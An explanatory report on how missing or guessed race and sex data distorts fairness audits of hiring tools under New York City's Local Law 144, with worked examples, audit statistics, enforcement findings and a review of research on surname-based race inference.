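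US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls this four-fifths rule only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to stop using a tool with poor results. Other laws prohibit discrimination, so a low ratio can still matter in a legal dispute.

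The auditor must publish the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown but leaves them out of the impact ratios. The auditor may also omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must then include a justification, the group's size and its selection rate. The audits have no data on people who never applied. This includes anyone passed over by software that searches a bank of résumés or decides whom to invite to apply, because the law does not cover such software.

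### When missing answers bias the ratio

Suppose a tool selects a share s of a group's applicants. Of those it selects, a share d1 disclose their race, and of those it rejects, a share d0 do. In a group of n people, the auditor then sees n·s·d1 selected applicants and n·(1 − s)·d0 rejected ones, so the selection rate in the audit is:

observed rate = s·d1 / (s·d1 + (1 − s)·d0)

If d1 and d0 are equal, they cancel and leave s, the true rate. The table shows what happens when they differ. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. The tool selects 50% of A and 35% of B, so B's true impact ratio is 0.70. In A, 80% of both selected and rejected applicants disclose their race.

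| Who discloses in group B | B applicants of known race | Selected | Observed rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 350 | 35.0% | 0.70 |
| 40% of selected, 40% of rejected | 400 | 140 | 35.0% | 0.70 |
| 80% of selected, 50% of rejected | 605 | 280 | 46.3% | 0.93 |
| 50% of selected, 80% of rejected | 695 | 175 | 25.2% | 0.50 |

When 40% of B disclose regardless of the tool's decision, the ratio is right on average, even though A's members are twice as likely to disclose. The missing answers only reduce precision, raising the standard error of B's selection rate from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points. But if selected members of B disclose more often than rejected ones, a tool that clearly fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it easily.

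This error can't be detected from B's share of the known applicants. B makes up half of all applicants but only a third of the known ones in the harmless case, where the result is correct. In the case where the ratio is 0.93, B makes up 43% of the known applicants, which is closer to its true share, but the result is wrong.

The formula multiplies the odds of selection by d1/d0, just as unequal response multiplied the odds of illness in earlier examples. A small difference in disclosure can therefore change whether a tool passes. B's ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.80 if selected members of B are only 1.24 times as likely to disclose as rejected ones.

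If selected applicants disclose more often than rejected applicants by the same factor in groups A and B, much of the error cancels out. If 80% of selected applicants and 50% of rejected applicants disclosed in each group, the audit would show a ratio of 0.75. Almost all of the error cancels out when a tool selects few people. If the true selection rates were 5% and 3.5%, the same disclosure rates would change the ratio only from 0.70 to 0.71.

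Selection and disclosure can also be linked through a common cause. The city allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and these employers may differ both in how many people they select and in how many disclose their race. Suppose each of two employers has 500 applicants from A and 500 from B:

- At one employer, the tool selects 60% of A and 50% of B, and 80% of all applicants disclose their race.
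- At the other, it selects 40% of A and 20% of B, and 40% of all applicants disclose.

Disclosure does not depend on selection at either employer. But in the pooled data, 320 of the 600 known A applicants were selected, compared with 240 of the 600 known B applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.75 instead of 0.70. Reweighting by employer would restore the 0.70 ratio by counting each known applicant as 1.25 people at the employer where 80% disclose and as 2.5 people at the other.

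This correction is harder than the ones in the federal employee survey, where OPM knew how many people in each group it had invited. An auditor can calculate the overall disclosure rate at each employer, but not the rate for B, because nobody knows how many of the applicants who did not disclose belong to B. If B's disclosure rate varied between employers differently from A's, weights based on the overall rates would leave some of the error.

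### Bounds on the sample audit

When the data can't show who the missing people are, an auditor can still calculate how much difference they could make. Gerchick and colleagues do this by assuming that all x applicants with missing information belong to a single group. If the tool rejected all of them, that group's selection rate is at its lowest, and if it selected all of them, the rate is at its highest:

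selected / (applicants + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Here "selected" and "applicants" count only the group's known members. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives bounds on the impact ratio.

New York City's rules include a sample audit to which this method applies. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 White applicants (52%). White applicants had the highest rate of any racial group, and dividing the Black rate by theirs gives a ratio of 0.84. When applicants are grouped by both race and sex, the tool selected 75 of 164 Black women (46%) and 215 of 412 White men (52%), a ratio of 0.88. The tool also assessed 250 people of unknown race or sex.

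| Assumption about the 250 unknown applicants | Ratio for all Black applicants | Ratio for Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the sample audit | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| All belong to the group in question | 0.51 to 1.27 | 0.35 to 1.50 |
| Divided among groups in the same shares as known applicants | 0.77 to 0.94 | 0.80 to 0.97 |

The bounds in the middle row are extreme because they require all 250 people to belong to one group and the tool to have treated them all the same way. The bounds for different groups also can't all be reached in the same audit, because the 250 people can't all be Black women and all be Asian men. Some of the 250 may have stated their race but not their sex, which would make the range for race alone too wide.

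The upper bounds of 1.27 and 1.50 also can't be impact ratios as the city defines them, because no group's selection rate can exceed that of the most selected group. If all 250 were successful Black applicants, Black applicants would become the most selected group and White applicants would have an impact ratio of 0.79.

The true ratio could fall outside even these wide bounds, because they hold the comparison group's selection rate constant. If 175 of the unknown applicants were Black people whom the tool selected and the other 75 were White people whom it rejected, the tool's selection rate for Black applicants would be 1.29 times its rate for White applicants, slightly above the upper bound.

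As few as 22 of the 250 unknown applicants could change the result. If those 22 were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected, and none of the others were Black or White, the ratio for Black applicants would fall just below 0.8.

The same thing could happen with a modest difference in disclosure. If the 250 had the same racial mix as the known applicants, about 38 of them would be Black. Assuming the rate for White applicants was correct, the ratio would be 0.80 if the tool had selected seven of these 38. That would mean 96% of selected Black applicants and 88% of rejected ones had disclosed their race. A gap of 8 percentage points in disclosure would therefore be enough for the sample audit to show 0.84 when the ratio for all applicants was at the 0.80 threshold.

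### Small groups

The sample audit also illustrates the 2% rule. Its only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women, and an auditor could leave it out because they make up only 0.7% of the applicants. There is a statistical case for leaving it out, since the group has only 17 members and selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But a few missing answers make the most difference in small groups, and omitting the ratio hides this uncertainty.

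Low disclosure alone can push a group below the 2% limit. Suppose a group makes up 3% of applicants, and 40% of its members disclose their race, compared with 80% of other applicants. The group would make up about 1.5% of applicants whose race is known, so an auditor who applied the limit to those applicants could omit the group's ratio.

Leaving out groups below a percentage limit doesn't guarantee that the remaining groups are large enough. The city's second sample audit, of a tool that scores people for "culture fit", covers 168 people of known race and sex. Four of them are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. They make up 2.4% of the data, which is above the limit, so the audit must report their impact ratio. Three of the four scored above the median, a rate of 75%, which ties with the rate for Hispanic men as the highest.

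If the fourth man had left his race blank, the group's rate would have been 100%. Every other group's ratio would have fallen by a quarter, from 1.00 to 0.75 for the 16 Hispanic men. But the three remaining men would have made up only 1.8% of the data, so the auditor could have chosen either to report the lower ratios or to exclude the three men and keep the ratios as they were.

### What the published audits contain

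Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of one tool used for one kind of job. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, far more applicants had missing information than complete information.

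In 53% of the audits, at least one reported impact ratio was below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. Most ratios were above 0.8, but 70% of all ratios had a lower bound below 0.8 when the researchers assigned all the missing applicants to the group in question. That 70% includes ratios that were already below 0.8, and for some tiny groups, a few missing applicants were enough to make almost any ratio possible, so the figure doesn't mean that 70% of the ratios were probably too high.

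The share fell to 28% when the researchers divided the missing applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. This calculation is still pessimistic because it assumes that the tool rejected every missing member of the group. If the missing applicants had been as successful as the known members of their groups, the ratios would not have changed. So even if all groups were equally willing to disclose, 28% of the ratios would depend on the tool's decisions about the missing applicants.

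Gerchick and colleagues also reviewed research on how employers collect demographic data and concluded that applicants who do not state their race or sex are unlikely in practice to have the same mix of groups as those who do.

Other gaps in the reports make it harder to investigate the cause. In 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't identify the job for which the employer used the tool. Auditors who pool data often don't show how much of it came from the employer that published the report. Without this information, an outside reader can't tell whether disclosure and selection are related because both vary by job or employer, and can't reweight the results to correct for those differences.

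The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, and employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) is named for this situation. The study found 13 audit reports, in which 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. But employers that expected poor results had more reason to decide that the law did not apply to them, so unpublished ratios could be worse than published ones.

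### Why race or sex is unknown

The city requires auditors to publish how many people have unknown race or sex, but not why. An applicant may have refused to answer, the employer may never have asked, or the employer may have the answer on record but the auditor never received it. In interviews cited by Gerchick and colleagues, auditors said they often had serious difficulty getting the data they needed. When most applicants in an audit have unknown race or sex, the collection process seems a more likely explanation than mass refusal.

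Gerchick and colleagues note that discrimination in hiring persists, so some applicants may withhold their race or sex because they worry that an employer will use it against them. This would probably make members of groups that face discrimination less willing to answer. Their lower disclosure rate would bias the impact ratio if the people who withheld the information were more or less likely to be selected than others in their group, but not by itself.

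Some applicants may not fit the available answers. The sample audits use two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories, and an auditor may have to count anyone outside them as unknown. Whether this biases the ratios depends on how the tool treats these applicants compared with those who choose a listed category.

The timing of the question may matter more than applicants' attitudes. If an employer asks about race only after the tool has chosen whom to interview, rejected applicants never see the question, so d0 is zero. The formula gives an observed selection rate of 100% for every group and an impact ratio of 1, no matter how unequal the tool's decisions were. An auditor would notice a rate of 100%, but the problem would be harder to spot if some applicants had answered earlier, for example when they created an account, and others only at the interview.

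If employers ask every applicant about race and sex before the tool makes its decision, the decision can't affect whether applicants answer. Any link between answering and being selected must then have another source. Age could be a common cause, for instance, if older applicants are less willing to answer and less likely to be selected. Answering could also affect selection if the tool or a recruiter saw the answer, so employers have good reason to store it separately from the application.

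### The case for self-reported data

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does not allow auditors to impute or infer applicants' missing race or sex data. One argument for this policy is that people know their own identity, while software that guesses it can make more mistakes for some groups than for others. Inference would also override the wishes of applicants who chose not to answer. And if several methods of guessing were available, an auditor could pick whichever made the tool look best. Gerchick and colleagues cite research on this kind of selective reporting, called "discrimination-hacking".

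The policy has a drawback, however, because employers that collect little demographic data can avoid using it. If an employer lacks enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use data from other employers, or test data that did not come from real use of the tool. The department has set no standards for test data and requires only that the summary explain its source. Test data appeared in 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. One audit gave its applicants scores from a random number generator, and another used test data that produced the same selection rate for every group. An employer that never asks about race could therefore publish an audit that looks better than that of an employer that asks everybody and reports that many people didn't answer.

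Auditors could learn more about applicants who do not state their race, without guessing it, by calculating their selection rate. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish this rate, which the law does not require. In the earlier example where the audit shows a ratio of 0.93, 595 applicants did not disclose their race, and the tool selected 170 of them, or 28.6%. If disclosure were unrelated to selection within each group, the rate for this mix of A and B applicants would lie between the two groups' observed rates of 46.3% and 50%, apart from random variation. Because 28.6% is far below that range, the auditor could conclude that disclosure was related to selection within at least one group.

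The test can't prove that the ratio is right. Selected applicants might disclose more often in one group and less often in another, which could leave the overall selection rate among applicants who did not disclose within the expected range.

Knowing the selection rate of the applicants with missing data also narrows the bounds. Suppose the tool had selected 100 of the 250 unknown applicants in the city's sample audit. The lower bound would assume that all 150 rejected applicants were Black and none of the 100 selected were, and the upper bound would assume the reverse. With the rate for White applicants still held constant, the range for Black applicants would shrink from 0.51–1.27 to 0.61–1.07. The employer already has this information, because the tool made a decision about every applicant.

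### Enforcement

When Gerchick and colleagues published their study, they knew of no enforcement action under the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

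Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the city drew the 32 companies it reviewed from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU. The review therefore left out companies that had published no audit or whose audits the researchers hadn't found. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

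The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But complaints, like answers to questions about race or sex, are voluntary. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. Hotline staff told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to call. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers are complying.

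The city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve how it handles complaints, check whether employers repeat their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

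Better enforcement could expose missing or incomplete reports, but it would not correct the bias from missing demographic data. An auditor who excludes every applicant of unknown race and reports how many were excluded has followed the rules, even if the resulting ratio is 0.93 when the true one is 0.70. To correct this, the rules would have to change, for example by requiring auditors to publish bounds on the ratio, or the selection rate for applicants who did not disclose their race or sex.

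The department has become more assertive under Sam Levine, a former Federal Trade Commission official who took over in 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), says the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Employers that break Local Law 144 face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

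Former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act, which protect workers from employment practices that create unfair barriers for groups such as women or Black people. Burrows considers these provisions one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for discriminatory software. Since Local Law 144 sets no consequences for a low impact ratio, weaker federal protection would make workers rely more on state and city discrimination law. The city's Commission on Human Rights handles complaints under the city's discrimination law, while a different department oversees the audits.

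## Tests of audits with race and sex labels hidden or guessed

Nobody can check New York City's published impact ratios without the missing data on race and sex. Researchers can run that kind of check when everyone's race and sex are recorded, by hiding some of the labels and repeating the audit. Yash Vardhan Tomar does this in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, using records from the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau household survey.

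### Hiding labels from an audit

The study uses four prediction tasks from Folktables, a set of benchmarks built from the survey. The tasks are to predict people's income, employment, public health coverage and moves between homes. For each task, the study splits the data into training and test records in 28 ways, by year or by state, and uses five random seeds for each split (a seed is the number that determines a program's random choices), for a total of 560 combinations.

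In this study, an audit compares five ways of training a model and recommends one:

- Ordinary training makes no adjustment for fairness.
- Feature mixing adds artificial records by blending people who have the same outcome but come from different states or years.
- Protected-group mixing does the same with people from different race or sex groups.
- Reweighing is Kamiran and Calders' method, which makes group and outcome appear unrelated.
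- Threshold optimisation gives each group its own cut-off, to bring the groups' true and false positive rates closer together.

Tomar applied four selection rules. One picks the method with the smallest gap in error rates among those whose accuracy is at most 1 percentage point below that of ordinary training. Exact ties go to the method that comes first alphabetically.

In seven scenarios, the study hid labels at random. In three others, people outside one majority group were a quarter as likely as its members to keep their labels. The majority group was a single combination of race and sex, so if it was White women, White men lost their labels as often as Black men did. The table shows how often the recommendation differed from the one made with complete labels.

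| Labels kept | Hidden at random | Hidden mostly outside the majority group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.1% | not tested |
| 50% | 29.5% | 36.5% |
| 20% | 38.2% | 43.2% |
| 10% | 42.2% | 44.6% |
| None | 60.2% | not applicable |

Across all ten scenarios, the recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. When Tomar kept every label and reran the audit with a different seed, the recommendation changed in 53.8%. He concludes that hiding some of the labels affects the recommendation less than rerunning the whole audit.

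The two figures are not quite comparable, as he acknowledges, because a new seed also changed which records the audit sampled, whereas hiding labels did not. Reruns on fixed records would probably have changed fewer recommendations. The 37.3% is a real effect of hiding labels, since nothing else differed between the audits. The high rerun figure mainly shows how unstable these recommendations are even with complete data. Many of the changes were between nearly equal candidates. Only 18.1% of comparisons had both a changed recommendation and a lead of at least 1 percentage point for each audit's choice.

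### When no labels are left

Only the 60.2% at zero labels is above the rerun figure. Without labels, reweighing gives every record the same weight and protected-group mixing has no groups to mix, so both produce the same model as ordinary training. The alphabetical rule then selects ordinary training, which counts as a change of method in the raw total if the complete-label audit had recommended reweighing. Counting these three methods as one lowers the 60.2% to 43.7%.

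This correction probably goes too far. With complete labels, reweighing and ordinary training produce different models, and if they had tied, the alphabetical rule would have selected ordinary training. So in the 16.5% of decisions that the correction reclassifies, the audit did switch from a model that used group labels to one that didn't. Tomar also compares the 43.7% with the original 53.8%, although merging the same three methods in the reruns could only have lowered that figure.

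A further test allowed only ordinary training, reweighing and threshold optimisation. The recommendation changed in 62.9% of audits without labels and 39.8% of reruns. This test has the opposite problem because it didn't merge identical methods. Whether losing every label changes the recommendation more often than rerunning the audit depends on what counts as a change.

### The proposed reporting standard

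Tomar proposes that every audit report should contain nine items:

| Question | What to report |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | All candidate methods; the selection rule and its tolerances; any candidates with identical predictions |
| How much is the comparison worth? | How often a rerun with complete labels changes the result; the share of labels available; who is missing labels, and whether at random |
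| Who bears the cost? | Gaps for combinations of race and sex; accuracy for the worst-off group; which group that is, and how often it changes |

New York City's law already requires some of this. Tomar knows of no standard that covers identical candidates, reruns or changes in which group is worst off.

Threshold optimisation shows why the last row matters. It narrowed the gap in error rates between combinations of race and sex by 8.7 percentage points on average, but accuracy fell by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-off combination. A report that gave only the gaps would have recorded an improvement. However, among the cases where threshold optimisation narrowed a race or sex gap by at least 1 point, only 1.7% would have passed the accuracy rule.

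An auditor who is missing labels would struggle to follow parts of the standard. The rerun figure requires complete labels. The auditor could calculate it from people whose race and sex are known, but it would then describe only those people. The auditor may also not know which groups are missing labels. Tomar has not yet tested the standard with regulators or other readers.

### What the benchmark leaves out

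The study hid race and sex labels only from the methods that use them to train or adjust a model. It used everyone's true labels to measure fairness and choose a method. A real auditor lacks those labels when measuring fairness, the stage at which missing answers distorted the hiring audits.

Whether a label was hidden also depended only on the person's group, not on their outcome or the model's decision. The benchmark therefore does not test the harder case, in which selected and rejected people disclose their group at different rates.

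Tomar's results also do not describe the US population. The Census Bureau publishes a weight with each person's record, but Tomar's formulas count each test record once. Suppose a model is right for 90% of records that each represent 10 people and 70% of an equal number that each represent 30. Its unweighted accuracy is 80%, but it is right for only 75% of the people represented. The study also limited how many records it took from each state and year, so large states could count for less than their share of the population. Neither choice invalidates a comparison of methods on the same records, but the size of a gap could be different in the population.

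### Dropping incomplete records

Auditors can drop records with missing data. Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019) found in *Fairness and Missing Values* that popular fairness toolkits deleted rows or columns with missing values, or assumed that the user had already dealt with them. The researchers examined Adult Income, records of reoffending in Florida and a list of *Titanic* passengers, and compared outcomes by two characteristics in each.

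In all six comparisons, the gap between groups was smaller among incomplete records than among complete ones. In the Adult Income dataset, men were more likely than women to be in the higher income category, by 11.2 percentage points among people with incomplete records and 19.9 points among those with complete records. Dropping the incomplete records widened the overall gap in five of the six comparisons, by less than 1 point each time.

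The missing values in these datasets were for attributes such as occupation or age, not race or sex, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of dropping people whose group is unknown. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also tried filling each gap with the average or most common value. This generally produced more accurate models than deletion did, but its effect on fairness varied.

Audits that guess people's race can also lose records. Xin, Hooker and Huang point out in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) that the usual method needs a name and an address, so people whose details are missing or don't match the reference tables may drop out of the analysis.

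### Guessing race from names and addresses

New York City does not let its auditors guess, but guessing is common where organisations can't or don't ask about race. US lenders, for instance, generally may not collect it for loans other than mortgages. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines two kinds of census data:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

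For each racial group, the method multiplies the share of people with a given surname who belong to that group by the share of the group's whole population who live in a given neighbourhood. It then rescales the results so they add up to 1 across the groups.

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are White, and that 20 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 5 in every 100,000 White Americans live in a certain neighbourhood. Multiplying each group's surname share by its neighbourhood rate gives 0.6 × 20 = 12 for Black and 0.4 × 5 = 2 for White, so the probability that a person with that surname in that neighbourhood is Black is 12/14, or 86%. A later version of the method also uses first names. *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes a way to use lists of names associated with each group when no table of names by race exists.

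The calculation assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) explains why this can fail. The census category "Asian" includes people of Indian, Chinese and Korean descent, who have different surnames and tend to live in different places. Census figures may also be wrong for a particular organisation's users. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) calls for work to adapt the method to LinkedIn's members.

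### Which way the errors go

An auditor can use these probabilities to assign each person to a group if the probability exceeds a cut-off, such as 50%. Alternatively, the auditor can give a person with an 86% chance of being Black a weight of 0.86 in the Black group and 0.14 in the White group. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows that the two methods can give very different answers.

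Their examples have two neighbourhoods, each with 100 loan applicants. The richer one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The auditor knows only where people live. The first two rows of the table use their approval rates, and the last two use invented ones.

| Approved in richer area | Approved in poorer area | True gap between A and B | Gap with a 50% cut-off | Gap with weighting |
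|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 100%, B 100% | A 0%, B 0% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| A 70%, B 80% | A 20%, B 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| A 80%, B 60% | A 40%, B 20% | 36 points | 48 points | 19 points |
| A 60%, B 40% | A 60%, B 40% | 20 points | 8 points | 3 points |

The cut-off labels everyone in the richer area as A and everyone in the poorer area as B, so differences between neighbourhoods appear as differences between races. In the last row, the neighbourhoods don't differ, and mixing the races under each label hides most of the true gap.

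Weighting is correct when people of different races with the same name and address have the same chance of approval. Otherwise, the error in a group's approval rate is:

bias = −mean(Cov(group membership, outcome)) / group's share of the population

The covariance is calculated within each group of people who share a name and place, then averaged across groups. If A members do better than their B neighbours, weighting understates A's rate and overstates B's, which shrinks the gap. If B members do better, weighting exaggerates the gap, as in the second row. On real mortgage applications, Chen, Kallus and colleagues found that cut-offs generally overstated the gap and weighting tended to understate it. The cut-off results varied greatly with the cut-off chosen. A high cut-off also deletes data, because the many people it leaves unclassified are dropped.

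McCartan and colleagues measured the error from weighting in North Carolina, where voter records include race. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than White voters to register as Democrats, but the weighting estimate of this gap was 24.1 points. The estimate from their own method, BIRDiE, was 48.5 points.

BIRDiE compares surnames within a place. Suppose 80% of people with one surname are Black, and 70% of them are Democrats. With another surname, 30% are Black, and 45% are Democrats. Everyone else is White. If surname has no connection with party among people of the same race and place, there are two equations:

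0.8b + 0.2w = 0.70

0.3b + 0.7w = 0.45

The solution is b = 80% for Black people and w = 30% for White people, a gap of 50 points. If equal numbers of people had each surname, weighting would give a gap of only 13 points. BIRDiE uses a statistical model to combine data from many surnames and places. It can fail if names themselves affect the outcome, as when employers discriminate against applicants with certain names.

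McCartan and colleagues note that weighting works for an algorithm's decisions if the race probabilities take account of all the information the algorithm uses. BISG probabilities would rarely meet this condition for a hiring tool that uses whole résumés, because BISG uses only names and addresses. Meeting the condition would justify weighting for selection rates but not for error rates, since true outcomes can differ by race among people about whom the algorithm has the same information.

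### What recent audits found

Xin and colleagues tested race-guessing software on 1.85 million North Carolina voters, giving each person the most probable label. The software labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters as White. The researchers matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters' when the researchers used reported race, and $3.42 higher when they used guessed race.

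Two errors had opposite effects. Mixing the groups would by itself have reduced the difference to $1.71, because many people labelled Black were White and vice versa. But because the software relied partly on where people lived, Black voters in mostly White areas were more likely to get the wrong label, so the group labelled Black was concentrated in areas with higher premiums. After the researchers allowed for age, sex and neighbourhood conditions, the guesses still overstated the difference, at $2.27 instead of $1.74. The premiums in this test could vary only by ZIP code, age and sex, which makes this kind of exaggeration more likely, whereas an insurer's real prices also depend on each driver's circumstances.

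Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) reached the opposite conclusion for online advertising in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*. They studied audits that target two adverts at the same audience and compare who sees each. They prove that using guessed race always understates a real difference in delivery and never creates a false one. With a 50% cut-off, 47% of the North Carolina voters whom BISG labelled Black were White.

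Suppose a platform shows a job advert to 8.7% of Black users and 11.3% of White users, and a neutral advert to 10% of both. In an audience with equal numbers of each, Black users make up 43.5% of those who see the job advert and 50% of those who see the neutral one. If half the people labelled Black are White, and 15% of those labelled White are Black, the measured difference shrinks from 6.5 percentage points to about 2.2, which a small audit could easily miss.

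The proof assumes that the platform treats wrongly labelled people like others of their true race. If delivery also depended on neighbourhood, labelling errors could exaggerate the difference, as they did with insurance. Imana and colleagues propose correcting the counts with error rates from data where race is known. In their simulations, the correction revealed differences that an uncorrected audit missed.

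Some researchers report a range instead of one estimate. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the US tax authority, which does not record race, audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Even the lowest value in this range indicates a large disparity.

### Guesses for people who did not answer

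Using BISG to guess the race of people who left the question blank can be inaccurate, because its probabilities describe everyone with a given name and address, and the people who don't answer may differ from the rest. Suppose half the applicants with a certain name and address are Black, and 40% of the Black applicants and 80% of the others state their race. Then 60% of the Black applicants and 20% of the others leave the question blank, so 75% of the people who leave it blank are Black. BISG would still give each of them a 50% chance of being Black.

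An auditor could avoid this problem by guessing everyone's race, even for people who stated it. Whether people disclosed their race would then have no effect on the result, although the guesses would still contain errors. The stated answers would help measure those errors, but only for people willing to give them.

The voter records that researchers use to check the guesses have a similar limit. SIEPR's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* reports that the tax researchers also validated their predictions on North Carolina voters. Until recently, the state required people to give their race when they registered, so few answers should be missing, but the records leave out everyone who never registered. Imana and colleagues advise auditors to remeasure error rates for each new method and location.
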